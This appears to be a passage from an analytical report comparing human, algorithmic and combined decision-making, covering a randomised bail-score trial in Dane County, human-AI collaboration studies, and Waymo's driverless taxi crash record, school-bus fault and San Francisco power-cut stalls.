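For the algorithm on its own, only its disagreements with the judge matter, because where they agree they make the same errors. Suppose the judge-alone group contains these disagreements:

| Judge's decision | Score's recommendation | Cases | Outcome on a signature bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 200 | 160 no new crime, 40 new crime |
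| Cash bail | Signature bond | 90 | Unknown |

In the first row, following the score would add 160 false positives and remove 40 false negatives, for a net increase of 120 errors. In the second row, following the score would remove 90 errors if none of the 90 people would have committed a crime, and add 90 if all of them would have. Decisions based on the score alone would therefore contain between 30 and 210 more errors than the judge's.

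The group where the judge saw the score can narrow this range. In both groups, the score recommends a signature bond for about the same number of people, and about the same number of them would commit no crime if given one. Suppose that 440 of these people got a signature bond and committed no crime in the group where the judge decided alone, compared with 470 in the group where the judge saw the score. Then at least 30 of the 90 people whose outcomes are unknown would have committed no crime, which lowers the upper limit to 150 more errors.

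This method gives a range rather than a single number, however many cases there are. A range entirely above zero still shows that the algorithm makes more errors. The method also works for any algorithm whose recommendations researchers can compute afterwards, including one that did not exist during the trial.

### What the trial found

Ben-Michael and colleagues used 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. The judge imposed cash bail at nearly the same rate in both groups, 25.2% without the score and 25.6% with it.

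The estimates for new crimes appear in the analysis code published by Shin, in *Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*:

| Change in errors, in percentage points | Judge with score, compared with judge alone | Score alone, compared with judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives | +1.8 | between −4.0 and +2.0 |
| False positives | +2.4 | between +6.7 and +12.7 |
| All errors | +4.2 | between +2.7 and +14.7 |

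The 95% confidence interval for the first +4.2 runs from about 3 points fewer errors to 11 points more. The data don't rule out considerable harm, though Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the judge's error rate as unchanged. The judge with the score would fail a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin.

The score alone produced clearly more false positives. The ranges in the table leave out sampling error. With it included, the result for all errors combined depends on how much weight each kind gets. The judge was reliably better than the score alone only if a needless cash bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime. In the longer paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), this threshold is 1.63 for missed hearings and 0.35 for violent crimes. The score alone was not reliably better at any weighting.

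The higher number of false positives is partly due to the threshold the county chose for recommending cash bail. The score recommended it in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A rule that recommends bail more often will usually produce more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks people well by risk. The researchers could have tested a version that recommended bail for only the riskiest 25%, which would have shown whether the county needed a better score or just a higher threshold.

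Shin warns that the researchers use these interim data "only to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions". But the final results from all the cases, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), were no more encouraging. In the group with the score, 28% of people committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without it. The score did not significantly change missed hearings, violent crimes, days in jail or racial fairness either.

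The score affected judges' decisions. Among people it rated 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge didn't. Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for why these different decisions didn't change outcomes.

One possibility is that the score predicted poorly in Dane County, since people with high and low ratings missed court at fairly similar rates. If so, a higher threshold would have reduced the false positives without making the score much more useful.

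Cash bail itself also prevents little misconduct. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. Among people rated 5, the score moved 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If cash bail deterred 5% of those 13, the score would have prevented less than one new crime per 100 people.

This also casts doubt on how the comparison counts errors. It treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would commit a crime on a signature bond, even if they would commit the same crime after paying, a limitation Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge. If bail rarely changes behaviour, even perfect predictions would do little for public safety, and needless bail would still put people in jail.

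The trial covered one county and one simple score. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), also found little overall effect. There were signs that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky. These are subgroup results from preliminary data, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test elsewhere.

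### Why the New York study looked so different

The best-known earlier study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), reached a much more favourable conclusion. It used a machine-learning model trained on the records of several hundred thousand New York City cases. In simulations, letting the model decide whom to jail could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means missing court, the risk that New York judges are supposed to consider.

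No judge used the model, so Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with selective labels in another way, by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones. Suppose lenient judges release 900 of 1,000 people, and 180 of those miss court. Strict judges with similar cases release 800 of 1,000, and 150 miss court. The researchers can have the model pick the 100 riskiest people among the lenient judges' 900 and count them as jailed. Because those 100 were actually released, the records show whether they missed court. If 60 of them did, then 120 of the remaining 800 missed court, which is 30 fewer than under the strict judges, with the same number of people in jail.

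This comparison depends on lenient and strict judges having similar cases. The largest simulated gains come from also releasing people whom judges had jailed, so they rely on a further estimate of how those people would have behaved. The researchers had to base that estimate on released people with similar records.

| | New York | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Simulation from past records | Randomised trial |
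| Algorithm | Machine-learning model | Points score with a fixed rule |
| Processes compared | Judge and algorithm alone | Judge, judge with score, and score alone |
| Strictness | Same jailing rate for both, in the main comparison | Score recommended bail more often than the judge |
| Main assumption | Jailed people resemble released people with similar records | The score affects behaviour only through the judge |

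The two results are compatible because a good model could outperform judges in New York while a crude score with a low threshold does not outperform those in Wisconsin. The New York study has a better algorithm and a fairer comparison, since it holds the jailing rate constant. Evidence from the Dane County trial is stronger, though, as it relies on fewer assumptions and shows how a judge used the advice. If New York judges had overridden the model as often as the Dane County judge overrode the score, they might have lost much of the simulated gain.

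In the New York study, Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges treat noise as if it were a signal. According to the review *Man and machine* (2026), judges struggle most with high-risk defendants, and a model trained only to imitate judges' decisions did better than the judges. Such a model follows the patterns judges share, without their day-to-day variation. Part of an algorithm's advantage may therefore come from consistency rather than better knowledge of risk.

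Judges may also have aims that the simulation left out, such as keeping a defendant in work. The same review describes a 2024 study by Ashesh Rambachan that makes weaker assumptions about what judges want. He estimated that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes was better than leaving all decisions to them. Whether replacing every decision was better depended on how one weighs jailing people against missed hearings.

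### Whether people and AI do better together

In Dane County, the judge with the algorithm was not clearly better than the judge alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024), a meta-analysis, looked for a general pattern in 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It distinguishes *augmentation*, where a person with AI does better than a person alone, from *synergy*, where the two together also do better than the AI alone. If a person is right 70% of the time, the AI 90% and the two together 82%, there is augmentation but no synergy.

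On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). They tended to fall short on decisions and did better on creating something, such as a text. They also tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI's advice.

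The benchmark is demanding because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or the system will be better, and picking the better one after seeing the results slightly overstates its performance. The average also covers very different tasks and designs, so it doesn't predict that any particular hybrid will fail.

The systems in those experiments were much weaker than today's. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues with 70 clinicians, tested a chatbot that made its own diagnosis and then discussed where it and the clinician disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the chatbot gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% for those using ordinary reference tools. The better design and stronger model clearly helped the clinicians, but they did not outperform the chatbot alone, which scored 90%, a difference that was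 not statistically significant.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a language model, Llama 3, in place of the Dane County score. They gave it the same 12 facts about each person and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It chose needless cash bail more often than the judge did, in every subgroup. Llama 3 came out in 2024, and a current model might weigh the 12 facts better, though it would still be limited to the information in them. Testing one would take little effort, since the trial's data are public.

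### Dividing the cases

People and AI can also share the work by deciding different cases. Suppose an AI system is confident about 600 of 1,000 cases, and gets 2% of those and 20% of the other 400 wrong. Staff get 5% of the first group wrong and 12.5% of the second.

| | Errors in 600 confident cases | Errors in 400 uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| AI alone | 12 | 80 | 92 |
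| AI decides confident cases, staff the rest | 12 | 50 | 62 |

Splitting the cases between the AI and staff works better than using either alone, even though the AI is worse than staff overall. If the AI took 600 cases at random instead of the ones it was confident about, there would be about 87 errors.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this idea in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its predictions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the automated cases, and showing people the predictions in the rest added almost nothing. The Swedish breast screening trial used a milder version of this policy, in which AI decided how many radiologists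 should read each image.

Learning where the algorithm is reliable is much harder for bail than for fact-checking, because researchers can't look up the correct bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues searched the Dane County data for the best rule about when to show the judge the score. For new crimes, their rule was to show it only for people with high ratings and a flag for violence, which would lower the error rate by about one percentage point. They conclude that the score is useful only in extreme cases.

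That conclusion seems too strong. The best rule of the opposite kind, which favours showing the score for low-risk people, had an estimated gain of 0.85 points, almost as large. For missed hearings, the opposite rule did much better, with a gain of 3.2 points against 0.1. The researchers also estimated these gains from the same cases they used to choose the rules, which tends to exaggerate the gains. The data therefore give little guidance on which cases to show the score in.

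Splitting cases between the system and staff has drawbacks that an error count leaves out. Staff may grow suspicious of the cases left to them, as Canada's visa officers might. If the system starts making high-confidence errors on one type of case, no person will be checking those cases.

### The case against relying on human oversight

Many laws and policies require a person to make or approve the final decision, to guard against bad algorithms. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, partly because of automation bias. The requirement can then make things worse by legitimising a flawed system without correcting it. An agency can defend an inaccurate algorithm by saying that the algorithm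 only advises, and can blame the employee who followed the advice when something goes wrong.

Green wants agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works in practice. He thinks the public or its representatives should then have a chance to reject it. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone.

The Dane County results support part of this argument. The judge went against the score in about a quarter of cases even after seeing it. The score alone would have imposed more needless bail, so having a judge decide prevented harm. But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant evidence that seeing the score helped the judge tell good recommendations from bad ones.

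The county's next steps fit Green's argument better. Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019) announced that from 3 January 2020 the county would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody. The final results came four years later. Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reports that the score had no effect on outcomes, but still describes it as a tool in use that commissioners need not follow. Such results would have been much harder to accept if the score had been deciding cases by itself.

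The county adopted the score to improve outcomes, and its own trial showed no improvement. That weakens the case for keeping it, even though Griffin and colleagues found no harm either and a printed score costs little. The county had paid for a randomised trial, which few governments do, and it should at least have waited for the results before extending the score to everyone.

One reply to Green is that a human decision-maker serves purposes besides catching errors. Imai mentions wanting to hold a person responsible rather than a machine. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, lists others, such as treating the affected person with dignity. A person facing jail may reasonably want to explain themselves to a human, even one who makes slightly more mistakes than a machine.

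However, an algorithm can weaken the responsibility that this reply relies on. Albright (2024) studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges can say they followed the recommendation if someone they release later commits a violent crime. This may help where judges jail harmless people for fear of headlines, but it also means that judges feel less responsible for the decision.

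Another reply is that oversight varies in quality, and that agencies can improve it with training, better displays and more time for each case. This is compatible with Green's position as long as someone measures the result. A trial like Dane County's can measure it without letting an algorithm make any decisions. An agency that already uses an advisory algorithm could run such a trial by hiding the advice in a random half of cases.

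Dane County (2026) announced a 12-month review of its pretrial system with outside experts, which is to produce a plan with performance measures. In the trial, cash bail deterred few people, so the review could do more good by testing alternatives to bail, such as reminders of court dates, than by looking for a better score.

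## Driverless taxis: crash rates and failures shared by a whole fleet

Driverless taxis provide direct evidence about an AI-only process, which the Dane County bail trial could not. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. Its machine-learning system does all the driving, on streets it shares with human drivers. In ambiguous situations, the car can request advice from a remote worker, which is a form of escalation.

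Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. About 100 million of those came in the first half of 2026, judging by the December 2025 total in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

### Waymo's figures

Waymo compares its crash rates with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas:

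| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 3 | about 58 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80 | about 437 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183 | about 1,024 |

Chance alone can't explain the gap between three serious crashes and the expected 58, even though three is a small count. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs up to about nine, which would still be 85% below 58. The count could be slightly low, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only if it can get the police report.

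Crash rates matter more than crash totals when a fleet is growing. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while crashes per mile fell.

The reduction in injury crashes varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 169, and these now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. In most of them the other driver probably hit the Waymo, which limits how many better software can prevent.

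### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo employees developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. It has four main steps:

1. Take police-reported crashes and total miles driven from the counties where Waymo operates. Keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven little.
2. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
3. Increase the number of injury crashes to allow for those that nobody reported to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, puts that share at 32%.
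4. Count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers collide, both of their cars count, just as a Waymo counts whenever it is in a collision.

The fourth step is to compare Waymo's cars with the rate of crashed vehicles rather than the rate of crashes. American police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first figure would make Waymo's cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

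Companies with driverless cars have had to report far smaller collisions than human drivers do. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. The comparison therefore leaves out minor bumps and uses crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which both sets of records capture better. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, but only if something touched the Waymo. If a Waymo braked suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other, the crash would not be counted. The same rule applies to human drivers in the police data.

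The correction for unreported crashes raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers by almost half. Without it, Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82%. Airbag and serious-injury crashes are not corrected this way, which if anything understates Waymo's reduction in those categories.

### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. To deal with the reporting problem, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They concluded that a reasonable person would not have reported 78% of them.

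That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, based on just two crashes.

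The institute is independent, but its study relies on crash descriptions and mileage from Waymo. The study still shows how much the choice of human benchmark matters. For San Francisco, Waymo's method gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 under Teoh and colleagues' method. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest is probably because Waymo's figure is weighted toward the busy streets where its cars work, while the institute's covers the whole urban area.

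The harshest comparison for Waymo would count every injury crash it reports (0.67 per million miles) but only the injury crashes police recorded for human drivers across the wider urban areas (1.49 per million miles). Even with this unfair comparison, Waymo's rate would be 55% lower.

Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Waymo wrote the study behind these figures with the insurer Swiss Re, as NBC Bay Area notes, so it isn't independent either.

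Waymo's injury rate is low partly because its cars often have nobody inside who could be hurt. About half of the Waymos in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty. If those crashes had caused injuries as often as the ones with passengers, the injury rate would have been roughly 74% below the human rate instead of 81%. This estimate is rough because the records for seven of the 64 crashes don't show how serious any injuries were.

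Empty driving also adds traffic. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). If half of all its miles were empty, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million miles with a passenger, still well below the 3.77 for human drivers. But trips that replace bus rides add crashes that would not otherwise have happened.

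Waymo's crash rates are also compared with those of average motorists, although many of its passengers would otherwise have used a human taxi or ride-hailing driver. Waymo says there are no public data on how often those drivers crash across the same range of outcomes. They might crash less often than the average motorist, or more often if they work long shifts.

Even so, police records, insurance claims and the institute's reading of the reports all show a large reduction in crashes. This is good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The evidence doesn't cover driving on freeways or in snow, or other companies, most of which don't publish their mileage.

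### Why deaths are hard to compare

The death rate from human driving in the United States has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). If the human rate is 1.26, then by the rule of three a driverless fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is lower.

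Waymo has driven further than that, but its cars have been in fatal crashes, each of which raises the mileage needed. In early 2025, one was in a multi-car wreck in San Francisco. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a car hit a man and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo that had slowed down.

The national rate is also a poor match for a fleet's record. It covers rural roads and freeways, and it counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash that one of its cars was in. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a closer comparison because they give the number of cars in fatal crashes, which was 4,895 over 222 billion human-driven miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

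| Fatal crashes in the fleet's record | Miles needed, against 1.26 per 100 million | Miles needed, against 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 238 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 377 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 500 million | 286 million |

With the second benchmark, 271 million miles would be enough if Waymo's cars had been in one fatal crash by June 2026, but not if they had been in two. A result that depends on a single crash, possibly caused by someone else, is weak evidence. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately.

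The company also points to a simulation of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many deaths in crashes like these. The simulation can't reveal deaths from new kinds of failure, because the simulated crashes all came from human driving.

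Software updates also make deaths harder to monitor. The fleet drives about 17 million miles a month, so a version that stays in use for two months covers about 34 million miles. Human drivers would cause about 0.4 deaths over that distance. No single version will therefore drive enough miles for its death rate to be meaningful, and the total for all versions is little help in detecting a fault in the newest one. Injuries are easier to monitor. Waymo would expect about 23 injury crashes in those two months, so a doubling would be noticeable.

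### School buses and an update that went wrong

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The system already had a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After the change, the system sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction that should move.

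Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet got the release. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations but had hit nobody. In December Waymo filed a recall, which only formally recorded the update it had already made.

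The update did not end the problem. In January 2026 the Austin school district said it knew of 20 cases that school year (Campus Safety, *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, 2026). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported cases had happened after the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles (Coglianese, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

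The regulator is right to ask about the update, but the rate of cases could have fallen substantially even though most of them came after it. The original fault lasted about two months, while the later cases may cover most of a year, with a larger fleet. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*).

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student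 Passengers* (2026).

It would have been better for the car to keep to its first decision. Waymo could reduce this risk by making the car remain stopped while its own sensors detect a stop arm, regardless of the remote worker's answer.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 Waymos stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, published by the county's transport authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

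Waymo's software correctly treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. But during a major power cut, cars sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before crossing (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). The cars got through 7,000 dark signals, but they sent more requests than the staff could answer promptly. The power cut also disrupted the mobile networks that the cars need to reach those staff.

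An invented example shows how quickly such a system can jam. Fifty remote workers who each answer one question a minute can handle 3,000 an hour, so they easily keep up with 1,000 cars that each send one question an hour. If a power cut makes each car send six questions an hour, 6,000 arrive in the first hour and 3,000 of them are still unanswered at the end of it. A new question then has to wait an hour, and the cars with unanswered questions are blocking the road.

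Waymo suspended the service that evening and later updated the software across the fleet. It also gave its emergency hotline staff more training and began to sort problems by urgency. California officials looked into the stalled cars, and San Francisco supervisors held a hearing in March 2026. Waymo apologised there but declined to say how long the cars had blocked traffic or how many remote workers it has per car. In May, the DMV updated its rules for autonomous vehicles to improve accountability and coordination with first responders, according to a headline in Autonomous Vehicle International.

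None of this appears in the crash statistics, but a delayed ambulance can lead to a death without a collision. Human drivers also cause jams in a power cut, but they don't all stop for the same reason, and a firefighter can tell a driver to move. An earthquake would be much harder to handle. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block streets just when rescuers need them.

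Before California approved Waymo's commercial service in August 2023, city officials had documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and holding up traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. One stopped car is a minor nuisance, so officials could learn little from these single stops about what would happen when hundreds of cars stopped together.

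### What the remote staff do

Remote workers advise the cars but, according to Waymo, do not drive them. They also take over some of a driver's other duties. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school. The child had minor injuries. NTSB says a remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. NHTSA and NTSB are investigating, and neither has published a finding on the cause.

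Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. However, an audit of normal operations is little evidence of how well remote assistance would work on a day when the whole fleet needs help at once. Waymo needs enough remote staff for the worst hour of the year, and paying them would use up some of the money saved on drivers. It would probably be cheaper to make the cars need less help, for example by letting them cross intersections where the traffic lights are out, or pull over, without confirmation. Waymo's update after the power cut seems to move toward this.

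### One update reaches every car

A city that wants human drivers to stop for school buses has to persuade them one at a time, including the new drivers who keep arriving, while Waymo changed the behaviour of 3,067 cars in 12 days. A good correction after one crash can make the whole fleet safer, which may be the AI-only process's greatest advantage over human drivers.

But the school-bus fault also arrived in an update. A staged rollout is the usual protection, but it may not help much against a rare fault. The fleet received 12 citations in about seven weeks, or roughly one per 13,000 car-days. A two-week trial on 150 cars would have covered 2,100 car-days and had only about a 15% chance of producing a citation. Close monitoring would catch more incidents than citations do, but the trial could still easily have missed the fault.

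Testing each release on the same set of situations would be more reliable. Waymo could run every new version through several thousand simulated encounters with school buses, traffic lights that have lost power, and emergency vehicles before any car uses it. These tests would catch only the faults someone has thought of, so Waymo should add new situations after each incident.

### How much safer a driverless car should be

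Some argue that companies should be free to deploy driverless cars as soon as the cars are safer than the average driver. Waymo cites modelling by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road-safety officials, objects to expecting these cars "to be flawless while quietly accepting a human driving record" with so many deaths.

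Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some region. Driverless cars that are 10% safer would save ten lives a year if they did all the driving. If cars that are 80% safer will be ready in five years, deploying the first kind now would save 50 lives in the meantime. But if early deployment delayed the safer cars by a year, 70 more people would die during that year, which is more than the 50 saved.

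Such delays are plausible. Uber ended its programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise stopped driverless operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. But companies learn from real driving, so early deployment could bring the better cars sooner.

Critics demand more than beating the average human driver, partly because that average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the human standard "way too low", and Teoh and colleagues write that having fewer crashes than people does not make a system "safe". If impaired people drove 5% of miles at ten times a sober driver's risk, the average risk would be 45% higher than a sober driver's. A car 10% safer than average would then be about 30% more dangerous than a sober driver. This objection is strong against a car that barely beats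 the average, but a car with 82% fewer injury crashes than average would still have about 74% fewer than a sober driver.

Another reason is that a whole fleet can make the same mistake at once. Waymo has a large margin for ordinary crashes. At its current mileage, it avoids about 53 injury crashes a month. A fault would have to raise its injury rate more than fivefold to cancel that benefit, and the company would notice such a rise within days. We can infer much less from this margin about emergencies, when the harm comes from cars that stop. A stricter crash standard would not have prevented what happened during the San Francisco power cut.

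Driverless cars also impose risks on people who never chose to ride in them. After Waymos killed animals, San Francisco supervisor Jackie Fielder urged state lawmakers to let residents vote on whether to allow driverless cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. Human drivers impose the same kind of risk, however, and pedestrians are among those who benefit most from the switch by Waymo's count, with 7 injury crashes instead of the 93 expected with human drivers. The institute's data include one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to confirm this benefit, and the cyclist crash rate was slightly higher than for human drivers.

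Finally, it can be hard to hold a person responsible. In the Austin case, the blame could fall on the worker who gave the wrong answer, the engineers who let that answer override the car, or the managers who set the workload. This may matter less to an injured person, because Waymo owns the cars and is the one company to sue. Punishment is a bigger problem, because a court can take away one bad driver's licence, but a regulator that suspends Waymo's permit removes every car, and most of the passengers then go back to human drivers, who crash more.

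The average human driver's crash rate seems to be the right maximum for driverless taxis, since they replace human drivers, and Waymo's rate of injury crashes is far below it. Shared failures need separate rules, such as a limit on how long a stalled car may block a road and a yearly drill in which many cars lose contact with the remote staff at the same time. Regulators lack the information to apply either standard across the industry. No national rule requires companies to report their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for a company that keeps its mileage secret.

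## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Waymo's taxis and Robodebt's online system acted without a person approving each decision. In the other five cases, people have so far made or checked the most important decisions.

| Case | What the system took over | Comparator | Main gain | Main new risk | Kind of evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, Sweden | Second reading for about 92% of women | Two radiologists | 44% fewer readings, 29% more cancers found | Misleading low scores; overdiagnosis | Randomised trial, two years of follow-up | Many Swedish regions are adopting it; the UK is running its own trial |
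| Prescription renewals, Utah | Routine authorisations | Doctors' renewals, error rate unknown | Access and doctors' time, neither yet shown | Renewals on incomplete information | Agreement with the company's doctors | Doctors still reviewed every renewal after seven months; the state added more pilots |
| Robodebt, Australia | Officers' income checks | Officers' calculations | Promised savings of A$4.8 billion | The same false debt for many people | Untested savings forecast | Launched in 2015, closed in 2020 |
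| Welfare screening, Amsterdam | Choice of applications to investigate | Caseworkers' earlier results | Fewer needless investigations, not achieved | Bias that tests had not shown | Tests on past cases, then a live pilot | Dropped |
| Visitor visas, Canada | Eligibility check for routine applicants | Officers, error rate unpublished | That check is 87% faster | Delay and suspicion for everyone else | Self-assessment and internal checks | In use for all countries since 2022 |
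| Bail, Dane County | Nothing; the score advised the judge | Judge without the score | None found | More needless cash bail if the score decided alone | Randomised trial | Extended to all eligible defendants before the final results |
| Driverless taxis, US | All the driving | Human drivers in the same areas | 82% fewer injury crashes | A whole fleet failing together | Crash records over 271 million miles | In service and expanding, with open investigations |

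### Whether anyone measured the old process

The Swedish and Dane County trials measured the old and new processes side by side, and Waymo's record can be compared with a benchmark built from human drivers' crashes. Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias, but its pilot had no proper comparison group. Utah and Canada have no published error rate for the doctors and officers whose work the systems take over.

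A measurement helps only if a bad result can stop the project. Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) knew before launch that about 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those calculated manually, and it launched anyway. Dane County paid for a good trial but didn't wait for the results. Amsterdam was the only one of the seven to drop a system after a disappointing test.

The old process also gets harder to measure once the new one has replaced it. In Canada, officers now do full eligibility reviews of routine applicants only in the sample set aside for quality checks, so any comparison depends on that sample. Utah can still measure ordinary renewals easily because most patients get them from doctors.

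### Outcomes, agreement or money

Sweden counted cancers that screening had missed, Dane County counted new crimes and missed hearings, and Waymo counts crashes. Utah counts how often doctors agree with the system. Amsterdam and Canada trained their models on past staff judgements, so both models learned to reproduce those judgements, right or wrong. DHS counted money, including payments from people who owed nothing.

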